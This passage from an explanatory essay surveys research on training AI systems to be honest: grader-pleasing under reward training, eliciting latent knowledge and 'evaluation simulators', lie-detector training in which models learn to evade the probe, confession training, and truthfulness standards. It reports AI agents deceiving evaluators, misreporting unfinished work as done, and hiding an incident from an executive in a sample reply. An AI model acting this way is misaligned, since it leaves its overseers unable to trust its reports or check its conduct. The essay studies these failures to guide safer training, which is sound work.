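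Training on reward doesn't always have these effects. Højmark and colleagues found that an OpenAI model increasingly sided with its grader as training went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after it was trained on tasks with checkable answers, and didn't find it. Olmo's training may have been shorter or offered fewer chances to exploit a grader, and the experiment measured whom the model tries to please, not how often it says false things. Still, the result is evidence that not all training on reward makes a model side with its grader.

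### Training without reward

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants developers to rethink how they train the most advanced models. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he traced recent misconduct by AI agents to imitation of human text and to reinforcement learning. Models trained on human ratings learn to produce whatever the raters approve of, and they can win approval by deceiving raters, flattering them or withholding information. Larger models that are trained for longer search more effectively for actions that serve their goals, so Bengio expects the misconduct to become more severe as models improve.

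He says words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand in this argument. A system trained by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing what its training rewarded, whether or not it experiences anything. His explanation could therefore apply to an agent with no concept of lying.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose building a predictor instead of an agent. The predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given the evidence. Its training text separates facts from things people have said. "The task is finished" is a claim about the world, while "The agent reported that the task is finished" is an event that the predictor has to explain, perhaps by the agent's wish for points. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone reads it.

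In a simplified case, suppose the evidence gives a 30% chance that the task is finished, and training scores predictions by their squared error. A prediction of 0.3 has an expected error of 0.21, and a prediction of 0.9 has an expected error of 0.57. A manager might be happier to read 0.9, but the manager's reaction doesn't enter the score, so training doesn't reward the predictor for pleasing anyone.

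This proposal rejects reward but still trains for honesty. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that safety would follow if developers could "bake honesty into AI" by changing the training objective and how they process the data. He therefore agrees with step 3, but thinks honesty should replace the usual objective, whereas most developers add it to a system they also train to succeed at tasks.

An honest predictor can still be part of a dishonest agent. In the two-box game, the planner would name the empty box even if its predictions came from a perfectly honest predictor. Bengio and colleagues would put planning into separate code that developers can inspect, and use the predictor to block harmful actions. This would stop the planner's false message if the code used the predictor to test whether the message would mislead the receiver, and the prediction was correct.

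Models can also pick up bad habits from other models' text, even if they are not trained with reward themselves. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher model that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made up justifications for its choices. Three other models learned to reason the same way just by imitating its answers. This could happen even when the training examples were dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so no example showed a broken rule. Bengio's predictor might resist this better than an ordinary model, because it would treat the teacher's justifications as things someone said. But developers who stop using reward but still train models to imitate other models could reproduce the problem they hoped to avoid.

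In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) grants that his system may withhold what it knows, though he expects it won't lie. Getting an AI to report what it knows, including things people can't check, is also the main difficulty for more conventional honesty training.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The simplest way to train honesty is to reward statements that a checker judges true. An agent trained this way learns to say what the checker accepts. If the checker consistently makes the same mistake, the agent gets more reward for repeating it than for correcting it.

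A developer could instead try to reward the agent for reporting what it believes. But developers usually can't observe an agent's beliefs, so they have to judge its answers by what they know themselves. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where a fact is latent if the developers can't observe it directly.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate the problem with the example of an AI weather reporter. It receives reports of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. During training it earns 1 point for each answer that matches the measurement and 0 otherwise. The developers also want to ask about sunshine, which the reports don't include. The AI may be able to guess well, because sunshine affects the temperature and the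 other measurements. But the developers can't reward correct guesses, because they don't know whether the sun was shining.

At least two policies do equally well in training. One gives the AI's own best guess, which Friedl and colleagues define as an honest answer. The other gives the answer its evaluators would believe. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that follows the second policy an evaluation simulator. Suppose that after training the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. The AI works out from the other measurements that it is probably windy, but the developers haven't noticed the fault.

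| Question | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator | What the developers would think |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the temperature? | 12 °C | 12 °C | Both are right |
| Is it windy, now that the gauge has jammed? | Yes | No | The simulator is right |
| Was the sun shining? | The AI's best guess | The developers' best guess | The simulator sounds right |

If every training question is like the first one, both agents earn full marks, and nothing in their rewards can tell them apart.

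Rewarding true answers is a reasonable way to pursue honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent are exactly the true ones. Correct feedback then rewards honesty wherever developers can give it. The difficulty is what the agent does where they can't, which is the subject of two further theorems.

Friedl and colleagues prove that when evaluators make mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward, however conditions change, is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the evaluators take a frozen rain gauge to mean dry weather on 20 of 1,000 training days, and the agent can tell that it was wet. An honest reporter says it was wet on those days and earns 980 points, while an evaluation simulator says it was dry and earns all 1,000.

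The other theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, as the developers do when the gauge jams. If the training method does not favour any of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour guarantees an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

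This result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests, because it rules out a guarantee of honesty but not a high chance of it. If real training methods favour simpler policies, and giving one's own best guess is simpler than working out someone else's, they might usually produce the honest reporter. They might also usually produce the dishonest one. The theorem doesn't cover methods that inspect the agent's internals, and the framework assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. If an AI's concepts differ from ours, it may not be clear what an honest answer to our question would be.

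The evaluation simulator could have learned which answers people accept after which measurements without any desire to mislead, much as the two-box planner learned which box people open. It could then answer falsely about the wind without representing its answer as false. In that case, training aimed directly at honesty would have produced an agent that says false things with no concept of lying.

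### Training with lie detectors

A detector that reads a model's internal activity might avoid this problem, because it doesn't judge answers only by what people can check. But using the detector in training gives the model an incentive to evade it. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether models trained this way became honest or learned to evade the detector.

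One dataset contains about 65,000 invented conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, an AI works for an entertainment app that has mistakenly recommended adult content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one says everything has been normal and mentions that use of the app is up 12%.

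Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the conversations and used it to help label the rest. When the probe flagged a reply, a careful reviewer examined it. Otherwise, a cheaper reviewer that preferred lies judged it. They used this arrangement because careful review is expensive. In the talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy said that examining one long record of an AI's coding work could cost thousands of dollars. Both reviewers were simulated with fixed scores: 2 points for a lie the probe missed, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie it caught.

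These payoffs fit the office agent's formula, with B = 2, h = 1 and c = 1. A false reply has the higher average payoff when the detector catches fewer than

(B − h)/(B + c) = (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3

of the lies. By this calculation, a detector that catches half of the lies should be good enough.

Cundy and Gleave trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several replies to each question and training favours those with the highest predicted reward. When the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's replies were deceptive. The calculation fails because it treats all lies as equally likely to escape detection. A model that tries many replies can find the kinds of lie that the detector misses, and those earn nearly the full 2 points. Penalties have the same weakness in Hochberg's model.

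Another method, DPO, learns from the labelled pairs without having the model write any replies during training, so it can't explore in the same way. Models trained with DPO produced deceptive replies less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector used in labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
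| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The result also depended on the strength of KL regularisation, a common penalty that lowers a model's training score in proportion to how far its replies drift from those of an earlier version. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of replies were lies that the detector missed. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

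Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, choosing training methods that explore less, keeping the model very close to an honest starting model, and holding a second detector out of training. Staying close to an honest model can help only if developers already have one. Cundy and Gleave's starting models had already been through honesty training, so some of the honesty in their results was there from the start.

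The experiment also makes detection easier than usual. A reply counted as deceptive if it contradicted information the model had just received, so the researchers always knew which replies were false. They also tested the detector on the same kind of conversation it was trained on. Cooney and colleagues found that several detectors did little better than chance on models trained to hide a belief. Such a detector would fall well short of the 90% that Cundy and Gleave recommend.

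### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI has tried giving honesty a separate reward. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 answer a request and then write a confession, a report on whether the answer followed the model's instructions and policies. A judge rewarded the confession only for its honesty, and the confession never changed the reward for the original answer.

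Suppose the office agent has earned 10 points for falsely reporting "done". If it would lose those points by admitting the report was false, it would have a reason to keep up the falsehood. Under OpenAI's scheme, it keeps the points and earns more for admitting the truth, so the scheme both changes the payoffs and rewards honesty directly. The agent still has an incentive to make the original false report.

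Joglekar and colleagues tested the model in situations designed to bring out misconduct, such as cheating on tasks and breaking instructions. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. But much of the honesty in its confessions was probably there before training, since training improved it only modestly. The method also assumes that admitting misconduct is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. That is plausible when the judge can check what happened, but otherwise the judge is in the same position as the weather reporter's developers, and a dishonest but convincing confession could earn as much as an honest one.

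A model may also confess sincerely and be wrong about what it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky suspects that this is a general problem with current models. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), he compares the part of an AI that talks to users with the German ambassador to Moscow in 1941, who seems to have believed his own reassurances until hours before Germany invaded. He bases the comparison on his experience of using two models, so it is only a hypothesis about how they work. If it is right, training could make the part that writes confessions perfectly honest, and users could still get false reports about what the rest of the system has done.

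### Training against misleading conversations

A speaker can mislead someone over a conversation without any one sentence being clearly false. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (October 2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues therefore measured how far a conversation moved the listener's beliefs away from the facts. This measure matched people's judgements of deception better than the others they tried.

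In one study of eight models in four kinds of conversation, the models deceived in about 26% of their turns even when their instructions seemed harmless. Models trained on human feedback deceived in 43% of turns on average, so that training does not guarantee honesty. The researchers then trained a model to deceive less, using reinforcement learning on whole conversations. It deceived 77.6% less than other models trained to follow instructions.

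This is close to the proposal that an agent should avoid misleading listeners, by whatever route it would come to do so. But the experimenters measured from outside whether the listener was misled, whereas the proposal has the agent estimate this itself. Measuring it from outside requires someone to know both the facts and what the listener believes. The experimenters choose the facts in an invented conversation, but in real use the facts may be what the listener was trying to find out.

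### A standard of truthfulness

Developers and regulators could also hold an AI to a standard of avoiding falsehood, instead of trying to find out what it believes. Evans and colleagues proposed this in *Truthful AI*. Their standard forbids negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the AI could feasibly have known this. Institutions would test systems before release and keep examining their statements afterward.

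The standard applies equally to every agent on the ladder. An office agent that reports unfinished work as finished violates it whether the agent keeps no record of its tasks, has learned a habit that was rewarded, or is lying in the full sense. Examiners can also apply the standard without settling what the agent believed, by comparing its report with a log, as Smyth and colleagues did.

This rule would be harsh for people, because we usually forgive honest mistakes. Evans and colleagues think it is reasonable to ask more of AI systems. An AI can talk to millions of people, so its falsehoods can do more damage, and developers can test and retrain it in ways that would be impossible with a person.

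One objection is that somebody has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues themselves warn that political interests could capture the institutions that judge AI statements and use them for censorship or propaganda. The risk is small for a claim that a file was opened, and much larger for claims about history, economics or a government's conduct. Limiting the standard to matters that a log or a measurement can settle would exclude many of the falsehoods people worry about most.

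An AI can also meet the standard while misleading people. The office agent's short summary contained nothing false, but it left the grader thinking the agent had opened all 40 files. An AI can also avoid false statements by being vague, since "The review has made good progress" is hardly ever false. Penalising only false statements could push systems towards misleading omissions and vagueness, so developers would also have to reward informative answers and check what readers conclude from them.

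Training an AI to meet the standard also brings back the weather reporter's problem. Examiners can penalise only the falsehoods they recognise, so an evaluation simulator would pass every test they could set. Friedl and colleagues also point out that truthfulness may be too much to ask, because an agent can't know everything but can always give its own best guess. Evans and colleagues allow for this by excusing falsehoods the AI could not feasibly have avoided, but examiners then have to judge what the AI could have known. With the file-reviewing agents, examiners can check the log to see which files the agents had opened, but they may have nothing comparable to check when an AI knows more about a question than any of them.
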